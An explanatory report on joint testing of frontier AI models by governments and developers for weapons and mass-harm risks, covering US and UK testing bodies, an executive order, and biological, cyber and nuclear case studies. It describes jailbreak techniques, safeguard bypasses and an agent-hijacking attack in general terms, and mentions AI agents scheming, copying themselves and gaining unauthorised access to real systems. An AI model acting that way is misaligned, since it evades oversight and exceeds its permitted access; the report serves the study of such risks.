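# Joint testing of AI models by governments and developers for national-security and mass-harm risks

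## What the risks are and who tests for them

In joint testing of AI models, a government body and an AI developer examine a model together, each contributing knowledge or access that the other lacks. They test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, attack infrastructure or cause harm on a similar scale. The work mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and much of it is pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases a model to customers. The United States and Britain both have such arrangements, and developers take part voluntarily in both countries.

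Some developers say they could not test for these risks alone. Microsoft does many kinds of testing itself, but it announced agreements with the American and British testing bodies in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). It wrote there that testing for national-security risks and large-scale risks to the public "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments". Whether that is right depends in part on how these risks differ from a product's other risks.

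### Security risks and product faults

A national-security risk is the risk that a model materially helps with a nuclear, biological, chemical or serious cyber attack, or threatens a state's security in some other way. Mass-harm risk is defined by the harm to victims, such as many people being killed or injured or a region's hospitals losing power, regardless of who the attacker is. The two overlap so much that companies and agencies tend to name them together.

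Ordinary product harms differ from mass-harm risks in that they occur often, and a company can find many of them by monitoring its product in use. For example, a chatbot might give a tenant wrong advice about a lease, or a hiring tool might mark down applicants from one part of town. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) separates the two kinds of risk in its testing plan. It lists bias, privacy and psychological effects under "societal impacts", which testers can study partly after release, from usage data and incident reports. It lists help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry and weapons acquisition under "dual-use capabilities".

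Attacks with weapons such as nerve agents are rare. A model may answer millions of harmless chemistry questions for every one from a person planning a murder, so its average performance in ordinary use reveals very little about the danger. Such attacks are also so severe that testing cannot wait for a first incident. The victims are mostly people who never bought the product and have no contract with the developer. They cannot switch to a safer competitor, and the customers who could switch have little reason to. Unlike unfairness in a hiring tool, which no one is trying to cause, these harms often involve a deliberate adversary who will keep rephrasing a question until the model answers. Testers therefore have to estimate the worst result that a skilled and patient attacker could get.

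The boundary is unclear in places. The UK government's plan counted large-scale disinformation among the dual-use capabilities, though much disinformation does its damage slowly and without a single catastrophe. Some severe risks also don't need a human attacker. The same plan had a heading for loss of control, where a model deceives its operators or copies itself without permission.

### The vocabulary of testing

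A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, as opposed to what its developer allows it to do. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a prepared computer system and retrieve hidden text. It also ran simulated attacks that required many steps in sequence. The model showed continued improvement on the capture-the-flag challenges and significant improvement on the simulated attacks. The second result is more worrying because a real intrusion usually takes many steps.

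Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. Suppose 200 biology students try to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, 100 with only a search engine and 100 with a search engine and the model. If 25 students in the first group and 30 in the second produce a workable plan, the uplift is five percentage points. It could be that small even if the model would pass any written exam on the subject, because the students could have found most of the same facts elsewhere. A high score on a capability evaluation is therefore a reason to measure uplift, but it does not show how large the uplift is.

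Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop misuse. For example, a developer may train a model to decline when a user asks how to make a nerve agent. One common safeguard is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers. If the main model starts to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the classifier cuts off the answer. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A user might present a dangerous request as a scene in a novel, or divide it into twenty questions that each look innocent.

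In red teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful results, using jailbreaks and other methods. For example, a red team might spend a week trying to get nerve-agent instructions past a classifier meant to block them. Microsoft compares this kind of adversarial testing to checking whether airbags, seat belts and brakes hold up under stress. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because red teams also have to imitate an opponent, which crash testers don't.

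These tests require different versions of a model. Red teamers testing the safeguards need the model with its safeguards on. In a capability evaluation, a refusal hides what the model could have done, so developers often give government evaluators a reduced-safeguard model, which has some or all of its safeguards removed.

Neither kind of test can prove a model harmless. If a model completes a simulated attack, testers learn that it can, but if it fails, they learn only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. In 2023, the UK government warned that evaluators may underestimate what a system can do and said that its institute would not designate any system as "safe".

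### The bodies that test

In the United States, developers deal mainly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The centre was renamed in autumn 2026, and its page on NIST's website is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that page, its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The new name follows from a September 2026 executive order that tells agencies to replace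 the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which is now part of the Cabinet Office. It tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator, and the UK government's founding paper gave it no responsibility for release decisions.

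Three other American agencies have relevant expertise. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), within the Department of Energy, is responsible for the nuclear stockpile, and its staff have classified knowledge of weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects US government systems, so it knows how states attack networks and how to defend them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), within the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power, water and hospital systems defend their networks. CISA's place in AI policy is unsettled. The executive order of June 2026 gives it a named role, but Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it was absent from the task force the White House announced in October.

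### From voluntary promises to an executive order

The arrangements began in July 2023, when leading developers gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments. In its own version, Microsoft (2023) committed, together with Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, to work with federal agencies on recommended standards for evaluating large-scale risks. That November the British government hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where participants agreed that those who develop AI systems and those who deploy them share responsibility for safety. Britain set up its institute at the same time.

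In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them. In August 2024 the US institute signed the first American agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. In early 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, which SecurityInformed described as a shift in focus towards cyber attacks, crime and weapons. In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported that the Commerce Secretary was turning the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Testing of unreleased models continued after "safety" was dropped from both names.

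The pace picked up in 2026:

- 5 May: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- Early summer: the government makes Anthropic suspend access to its model Claude Fable 5, under an export-control ban that it later lifts.
- 14 July: the White House launches Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
- August: the White House completes a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports, does not publish it.
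- 29 September: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a one-page voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits.
- 4 October: the president announces a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy.
- 3 December: officials and the signatories set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December for hiring an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards.

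### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five sections. Section 1 states the policy, section 2 covers the clearinghouse, and section 3 contains the provisions on testing. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

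**Benchmarking, section 3(a).** The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with other offices, had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials are to share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets the officials decide what to share. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out soon after the signing that, because of the secrecy, developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria.

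Under section 3(a), the director of the NSA also decides whether to designate a model as a covered frontier model. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, the parent of CAISI, is consulted on the design of the process, but the clause on designation does not mention it. Ropes & Gray called giving this decision to an intelligence agency a significant institutional choice.

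Under section 3(b), the agencies must design a voluntary framework for access to models. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. It can then give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, get the model early and can use it to repair their own systems.

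The 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. They are a maximum, so a one-week review would also comply. No provision covers what happens if the evaluators find something alarming on day 29. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the resulting gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to identify the risks.

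**Protections for company information, section 3(b)(ii).** Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone inside the government leaks or steals the material), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order defines none of these requirements, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise the terms before opting in. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to base any lawsuit on a contract or a statute.

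**The clearinghouse, section 2(d).** The Treasury, working with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, must form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It tests software, whereas section 3 covers testing models. The participants divide up the search for vulnerabilities, confirm which ones are real and decide what to repair first. The reason for it is that AI models now find flaws on a scale that "we have not seen before", as a White House official told Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) says the clearinghouse works by screening incoming reports and removing duplicates before CISA's existing disclosure programme takes them up. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces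 deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for it were overblown but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Its funding is also uncertain, as the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for it in its 2027 budget.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development or release of AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the government keeps its powers under other laws, and section 5(a) expressly preserves every agency's existing legal authority. This is why the export-control ban on Anthropic could coexist with the order's disclaimer of licensing. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the whole arrangement in *The Many Open Questions*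 as a de facto licensing system.

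## The argument that companies cannot test alone

Microsoft gave only part of its reasoning when it wrote that this testing must "necessarily" involve governments. The rest of the argument is scattered across posts and reports that developers and their industry body have published since 2023. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Only people with knowledge that governments hold can recognise some of the dangers.
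2. The company has the model, the skill to draw out its abilities and the power to change it.
3. Neither side can hand its part over whole, because of secrecy law, security and trade secrets.
4. The harm would fall on the public, so the company should not be the sole judge of the risk.

The conclusion is that governments and companies must test together.

### The premises in the developers' texts

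Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came to the claim about government knowledge through work on biological risks. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project with biosecurity experts and adds that national security communities already had expertise for building such tests. The company's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) makes the claim more firmly, stating that for national security risks "much of the required expertise will reside within government agencies". Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) explains that some of the relevant capabilities are classified, so only certain governments can evaluate them effectively. But the same sentence concedes that companies and universities can develop "the vast majority of tests".

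In 2026, Microsoft described the necessary expertise as "uniquely held" by the American and British testing bodies and the agencies they work with. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote on LinkedIn that technology companies couldn't carry out these evaluations on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a weaker claim. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among member firms, says that outside testers "may be particularly helpful" in classified or highly specialised areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. Google declined to comment on the agreement that its DeepMind unit signed in May 2026, according to The Star's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (2026).

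The claim about what companies hold is less controversial. The Frontier Model Forum points to internal teams' deep knowledge of their own systems. Testing a model also takes skill. In its 2023 post, Anthropic estimated that experts need more than 100 hours with a model to find out what it can do, and that they may first have to learn how to jailbreak it, so one poor answer to one question reveals very little. Only the company can change the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute found and reported weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, but OpenAI had to retrain the classifiers and repair the product.

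Anthropic's account of its nuclear work with the NNSA is the clearest text on secrecy. The company wrote that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information made it hard for "a private company acting alone" to evaluate nuclear risks. The agency had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Trade secrets are another obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a company's tests exactly if sharing the techniques would reveal its intellectual property. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum they need.

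Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that companies should not be the only judges of their models' safety. In its 2024 post on third-party testing, Anthropic called its own internal testing policy insufficient because it relies on decisions by "single, private sector actors". Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that democratic governments should make the critical decisions on frontier safety, "not solely" the companies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* adds that risks can arise because governments lack the information they need to respond.

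The British government agrees with the conclusion. The AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* calls sustained two-way collaboration between government and companies "essential".

### Competence and legitimacy

The first three premises are about competence. A company could run the tests alone if a government could tell it everything the government knows about weapons, and the government could run them alone if the company could give it the model and its best engineers. Secrecy is supposed to prevent both transfers. Without it, the first two premises would show only that one side has to share information with the other.

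Companies and governments can each go some way towards testing alone. Defence contractors employ people with security clearances, and an AI company could do the same and have these employees judge its model's answers. The government would still decide who gets a clearance and what they may see, and the cleared employees could not explain their findings to the uncleared engineers who have to fix the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and alter the model. Anthropic noted in 2024 how easily an outsider can retrain such a model, for example for hacking. A government with enough skilled staff could test these models without the developer's help.

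The fourth premise is about legitimacy, and it would hold even if the company knew every secret. A drug company usually knows more about its new drug than anyone else, but most people still don't want it alone to decide whether the drug is safe. In the 2024 post, Anthropic itself compared AI with food, medicine, cars and aerospace, all of which have product safety standards and testing regimes.

The two parts of this argument call for different testers. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes "supplementation", in which outsiders add expertise that the company lacks, from "confirmation", in which they check the company's conclusions. Supplementation depends on outsiders working smoothly with the company's teams, but those who repeat the company's tests to confirm them must stay independent of the development process. CAISI and the AI Security Institute try to do both jobs, often on the same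 model in the same weeks.

### A secret the company does not know

A company might not notice that its model had pieced together a secret the company doesn't know. Suppose that one step in building a weapon depends on an unusual way of treating a metal. The government classified the method decades ago, and nobody at the company has heard of it. The model's training data include thousands of metallurgy papers and old patents. None of them contains the method, but together they contain enough to work it out. A tester at the company asks the model several times how it would carry out this step. The model gives five plausible answers, and the tester has no way to recognize that one of them is the classified method.

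The tester can't tell which answer is right. A metallurgist might reject two of the answers as bad physics, which leaves three. A literature search won't help, because the right answer isn't in the literature, and the company can't build the part to see which method works. A cleared weapons scientist might need only a minute to identify the right answer. She would also have known to ask about that step, which the company had no reason to pick from among a thousand others.

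If she tells the company that the third answer is the dangerous one, she reveals the secret. So she can only say something vaguer, such as that the model's answers in this area are a concern.

Without her, the company could still track how well the model solves unclassified problems in the same field and treat rapid improvement as a warning. It could also block the whole subject, but Anthropic pointed out in its nuclear account that an overly cautious system might refuse ordinary coursework in nuclear engineering. Neither measure would show whether the model had found the method.

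The thought experiment supports the claim about government knowledge only if the answer is missing from the public literature, outsiders cannot safely check it by experiment, and the government knows it. If a model designed a toxin that no state programme had ever made, a cleared chemist would have no file to compare it with and might do no better than a good professor. How often all three conditions hold varies widely between kinds of risk.

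### Nuclear and chemical weapons

Nuclear weapons are the real case closest to the thought experiment. The physics is in textbooks, but much of the engineering is classified, and no company can check a weapon design by building it. Government knowledge is therefore needed to judge whether a model's answers about weapon design are right. According to NIST, CAISI's May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, which allows for this kind of work.

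Other nuclear risks are easier for outsiders to study. A model might help someone steal nuclear material from a civilian site or sabotage a power plant, and many people outside government work on preventing that. The Frontier Model Forum did preliminary research on these risks with nuclear security experts. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) helped arrange two virtual meetings and a series of consultations between AI and nuclear security experts in the second half of 2025. The resulting report recommends permanent channels of communication between developers and the nuclear security community. This suggests that much of the knowledge developers lack is specialised but not secret, although some details, such as the guard rota at a particular plant, are confidential.

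Chemical weapons are somewhere in between. The Chemical Weapons Convention names the main nerve agents in a public annex, and an experienced private chemist can often tell whether a proposed route to one of them is sound without making anything. Some of the tricks for getting past a safeguard also use ordinary chemistry, such as the Frontier Model Forum's example of alternative notations for chemical compounds, which a tester needs some training to exploit. But a private chemist is unlikely to know how past state programmes solved the problems of large-scale production and storage.

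Little public evidence shows how much government chemists have added in practice. According to OpenAI, CAISI had been evaluating its models in chemistry and biology for more than a year by September 2025. The company's account of the partnership describes security flaws in an agent and weaknesses in biological safeguards but reports no chemical result.

### Biological weapons and the Hong trial

In biology, private and academic experts can do much more. For its 2023 project, Anthropic had leading biosecurity experts spend more than 150 hours with a model, through a secure interface without the monitoring used on the public product. They first worked out which information was dangerous and how someone would have to combine it to cause harm. They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most areas. Anthropic concluded that models without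 safeguards could help a would-be attacker more than the internet alone could. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but might become a real danger within two to three years. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had also hired private firms such as Gryphon Scientific to build tests.

Expert readers can judge whether an answer is correct, but not whether a beginner could use it at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. They assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Without human guidance,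 they used harmless materials to work on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people (5.2%) did so with the models and five (6.6%) without them, so there was no sign of uplift on that measure. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with the models also got further through most tasks, even when they didn't finish.

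Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with the AI models making success about a quarter less likely. A very large benefit is improbable.

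The trial also had less statistical power than its designers had intended. They had expected 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a difference on the main measure is therefore poor evidence that the models gave no help. Participants also started with models that are now old, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

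Most of the team that ran the trial worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, and one of the two senior authors was at METR, a private group that evaluates AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the work. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design. Staff at six AI developers helped design and run the trial, which used the models without safety classifiers. The published design does not depend on classified knowledge, although national security experts sat on the advisory board, which advised on the design and weighed the risks of publishing.

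Companies and outsiders did this testing jointly, without a government partner. It fits the premise that testers need something from the company, but it counts against the claim that only governments have the expertise to measure biological uplift. It also gives a reason not to rely on expertise alone, whoever has it. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and practised forecasters had predicted that 27% of people would complete the core tasks with the models and 12% without, and both figures were far too high.

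Governments still have a role in testing for biological risks. The trial by Hong and colleagues did not require participants to acquire materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Because it used harmless materials, it also could not show whether the product of such a project would work as a weapon. People with access to the records of former state weapons programmes may be best placed to judge that, and only intelligence agencies are likely to know which groups are now trying to make biological weapons.

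### Cyber attacks

A tester can check most answers about hacking by running them. If a model writes code to break into a program, the tester installs the program on an isolated computer and tries the code. Seeing whether it works doesn't require a security clearance, so one of the conditions in the thought experiment doesn't hold for most hacking questions. There is also plenty of expertise outside government, because companies have been paying people to attack their own systems for decades.

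The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a good example. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, which led the government to impose export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to older and rival models, and that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic needed no secret information to make this comparison, but with two of its products unavailable to customers, it had an obvious interest in the result. The episode supports the premise about who should judge more than the one about government knowledge.

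Developers are also writing their own rules for such cases. In the same post, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and the Frontier Model Forum has since published a shared framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is. A company applying such rules can compare its model with public tools and other models, but not with the private tools of a hostile state. The NSA may be able to make that comparison.

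Companies also need help with physical infrastructure, though more with equipment than with secrets. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They estimated that the model cut the work of reconstructing an attack from several weeks to three hours. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says that neither the laboratory nor the company could have done this without the other, and calls that "the central logic" of the company's public-private partnerships. An AI company has no water plant to practise on, but it could conceivably rent a realistic simulation from an equipment maker, whereas it couldn't get the design of a warhead that way.

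It therefore seems odd that the classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, where outsiders can check the most for themselves, and not nuclear weapons, where they can check the least. Agencies may want to hide which attacks they consider hard, since that would reveal something about their own abilities. Or the benchmark may cover only cyber because cyber attacks were the urgent problem of 2026. Neither reason implies that private testers cannot recognise a dangerous hacking tool.

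### AI agents acting outside their instructions

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or using websites. Some of the worst outcomes would involve an agent doing something nobody asked for, such as breaking into a computer that was not part of its task. Testers also look for scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people in charge of it.

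This kind of testing uses almost no classified knowledge. The evidence is in the company's own logs and training records, and the outside groups best known for such tests are private. The Frontier Model Forum cites METR for testing whether models can do AI research on their own and Apollo Research for its methods of detecting scheming. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it later said it was planning an independent review with METR.

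A government may well want to hear about such an incident, since a foreign company's agent inside a hospital's network is a matter for the authorities in the hospital's country. But that doesn't mean the government knows anything the company doesn't. For this risk, the case for outside testers is almost entirely that the company controls the evidence and shouldn't judge itself. METR can address both problems if the company gives it access.

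### Partnership or regulation

The principle that a company shouldn't be the sole judge of its models' risks may justify stronger oversight than supporters of partnership want. If the principle is sound, it seems strange to let the company decide whether anyone else judges them. An independent regulator would not need the company's consent.

In 2023, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability* asked for mandatory red teaming by outsiders as a condition for releasing advanced systems. It suggested that either independent researchers or a central body such as NIST could do this. The 2024 post on third-party testing predicted that the law would eventually require such tests for the wide release of AI models. After the export controls, Anthropic wrote that rules for the industry should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. By July 2026, OpenAI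 had moved partway towards this position. Lehane asked for clear requirements on companies, including independent audits and incident reports, as well as federal testing with a stronger CAISI.

The usual reply is that the tests are not ready. In 2024, Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which standards would be appropriate and that the way to find out was to build a trial version of the regime. A law that required the wrong test might achieve nothing, and one that required a very expensive test would favour the richest companies. This is a reasonable argument for a period of voluntary testing, but it gets weaker as the tests improve, and it was more than two years old when the White House finished its voluntary framework in August 2026.

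A better reply is that partnership and regulation can partly be combined. A regulator with full legal powers would still need weapons experts to interpret some of the model's answers and company engineers to draw out its abilities, so the premises about competence apply to a regulator as much as to CAISI. They show that government and company have to work together during a test, but not that the company should be free to refuse one. Binding rules have their own problems, which depend on what powers the tester would have over a release.

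### What companies gain

Partnership also gives companies benefits that have little to do with safety. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, a commentary for the technology site TechRadar, Schwartz suggested that a government agency's "stamp of approval" would help OpenAI win trust and that the company wouldn't want its rivals to get one first. He also warned that lobbying for favourable rules could undermine the purpose of the American institute.

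In its post on Fable 5, Anthropic sought to reassure customers by writing that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be true, but the account comes from the company, which had good reason to choose the most flattering words.

People and resources also move between government and developers. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, later joined Anthropic, according to The Star. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators, provide computing power for government testing, and contribute evaluations the government could use across the field. An agency that relies on a company's computers and tests may find it harder to fail that company's model, and may come to measure what the company already measures well.

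The argument from secret knowledge can also help companies avoid testing by the American states. Lehane used it to argue that states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, also wanted evaluation led at the federal level because of the national security implications. A single federal tester is more convenient for developers than fifty state ones. The argument is correct for weapon design, but it is much less convincing for runaway agents, because a state could hire METR as easily as the federal government could.

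In its 2024 post on third-party testing, Anthropic acknowledged that AI companies with enough money could capture a regulator, and it argued that the remedy was testing capacity independent of large companies. Without such capacity, a government has to take the companies' word for everything, which would give them even more influence. This answers the charge of undue influence well if the agency has its own budget and computers, but less well the more resources it borrows from the companies.

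Close relations with the government did not protect Anthropic much either. By its own account, the company had worked with US government partners on testing for nearly two years when the government imposed export controls on two of its newest models, three days after their release.

### What agencies have actually contributed

The premise about government knowledge also depends on agencies having people who can apply that knowledge to an AI model. Jessica Ji, a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said government agencies often lack the computing power and technical staff of large technology companies, according to *U.S. Secures Early Access to Frontier AI Models Amid Cybersecurity Alarms*. A nuclear physicist who has never tried to jailbreak a model may learn nothing from testing one, and her expertise may not help if her agency can't spare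 her for 100 hours.

The record so far is better than this suggests. NIST says that CAISI has assembled scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, in July 2025 and found two security flaws. The flaws at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections, but CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent itself. OpenAI says the combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In the same year, the AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, mostly in its safeguards against biological misuse.

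These results are good evidence that government testers can find things a developer has missed, but weaker evidence that only governments could have found them. The attack on ChatGPT Agent took ingenuity in two technical fields, and OpenAI mentions no classified information in its account. The British team combined skill in red teaming with knowledge of biosecurity, as some teams outside government also do. Unlike real attackers, it also had access to unreleased safeguards and to the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. A private team with the same access might have found many of the same weaknesses.

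## How a weapons agency and a company test for nuclear risk

A private team would find it much harder to test for nuclear weapons risks than to look for flaws in a web-browsing agent. Anthropic has worked on these risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) since April 2024. NNSA staff attacked Claude models for about a year, and the agency and Anthropic then used what the staff had learned to build a safety classifier. Their work is the clearest case of joint testing so far, largely because of an unusual law.

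### Secret from the moment it exists

US law restricts nuclear weapons information automatically, whereas most government secrets require an official to decide that a document needs protection. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the strict controls of the wartime Manhattan Project, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*. The 1954 Act that followed has a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

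Lawyers have read the words "all data" to mean that such information is secret as soon as anyone, anywhere, creates it. *Born secret*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that the doctrine can make it a crime to discuss information that is already public, and that the Department of Energy itself has called the doctrine controversial. A committee of the House of Representatives examined it in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), along with secrecy orders on inventions and controls on cryptography research.

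The Act is much older than AI models, but on this reading its definition has no exception for text written by a machine. If Claude worked out a real design detail from published physics papers, that detail would presumably be Restricted Data, even if nobody at Anthropic had ever seen a classified file. An engineer who tested for this and succeeded would have produced a weapons secret on an ordinary company computer, and no official could tell her that she had. A company acting alone therefore has a good reason not to test thoroughly.

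The law allows companies to do some testing themselves. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI ran its own red teaming on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model could give general information on common routes to such weapons, and in some cases it shortened research by several hours without a loss of accuracy. A company can learn this by comparing a chatbot with a search engine, which doesn't require classified information.

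### A year of red teaming

In late 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. Anthropic had prepared the model for government use through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed the test was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. There, a weapons scientist can include classified details in a question and compare the answer with what she knows, without the question or answer passing through the company's ordinary systems.

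The models changed faster than the NNSA could test them. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, two months after the agency had started testing its predecessor, and the pilot programme ran until February 2025 so that the agency could test the newer model too. Brandon Williams, who now heads the NNSA, has said that the government can't keep up with industry on a procurement cycle of five to seven years. According to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*, he was speaking as the agency announced its first cloud environment authorised across the organisation for secret and restricted data, set up with Amazon Web Services. The environment is meant for the agency's own scientific work, but a similar one could shorten the wait before each new commercial model is tested.

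Anthropic did not disclose the testers' findings because the subject is sensitive, so the public doesn't know whether Claude ever correctly answered a question whose answer is classified. The later decision to build a classifier is weak evidence that the NNSA saw something worth guarding against, since a cautious agency might have wanted one anyway.

### Turning secrets into a list of warning signs

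By the end of the year, NNSA staff knew a good deal about Claude that they couldn't tell Anthropic. But they could give the company a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the two to share it. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams then used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations in real time, much as a spam filter sorts email.

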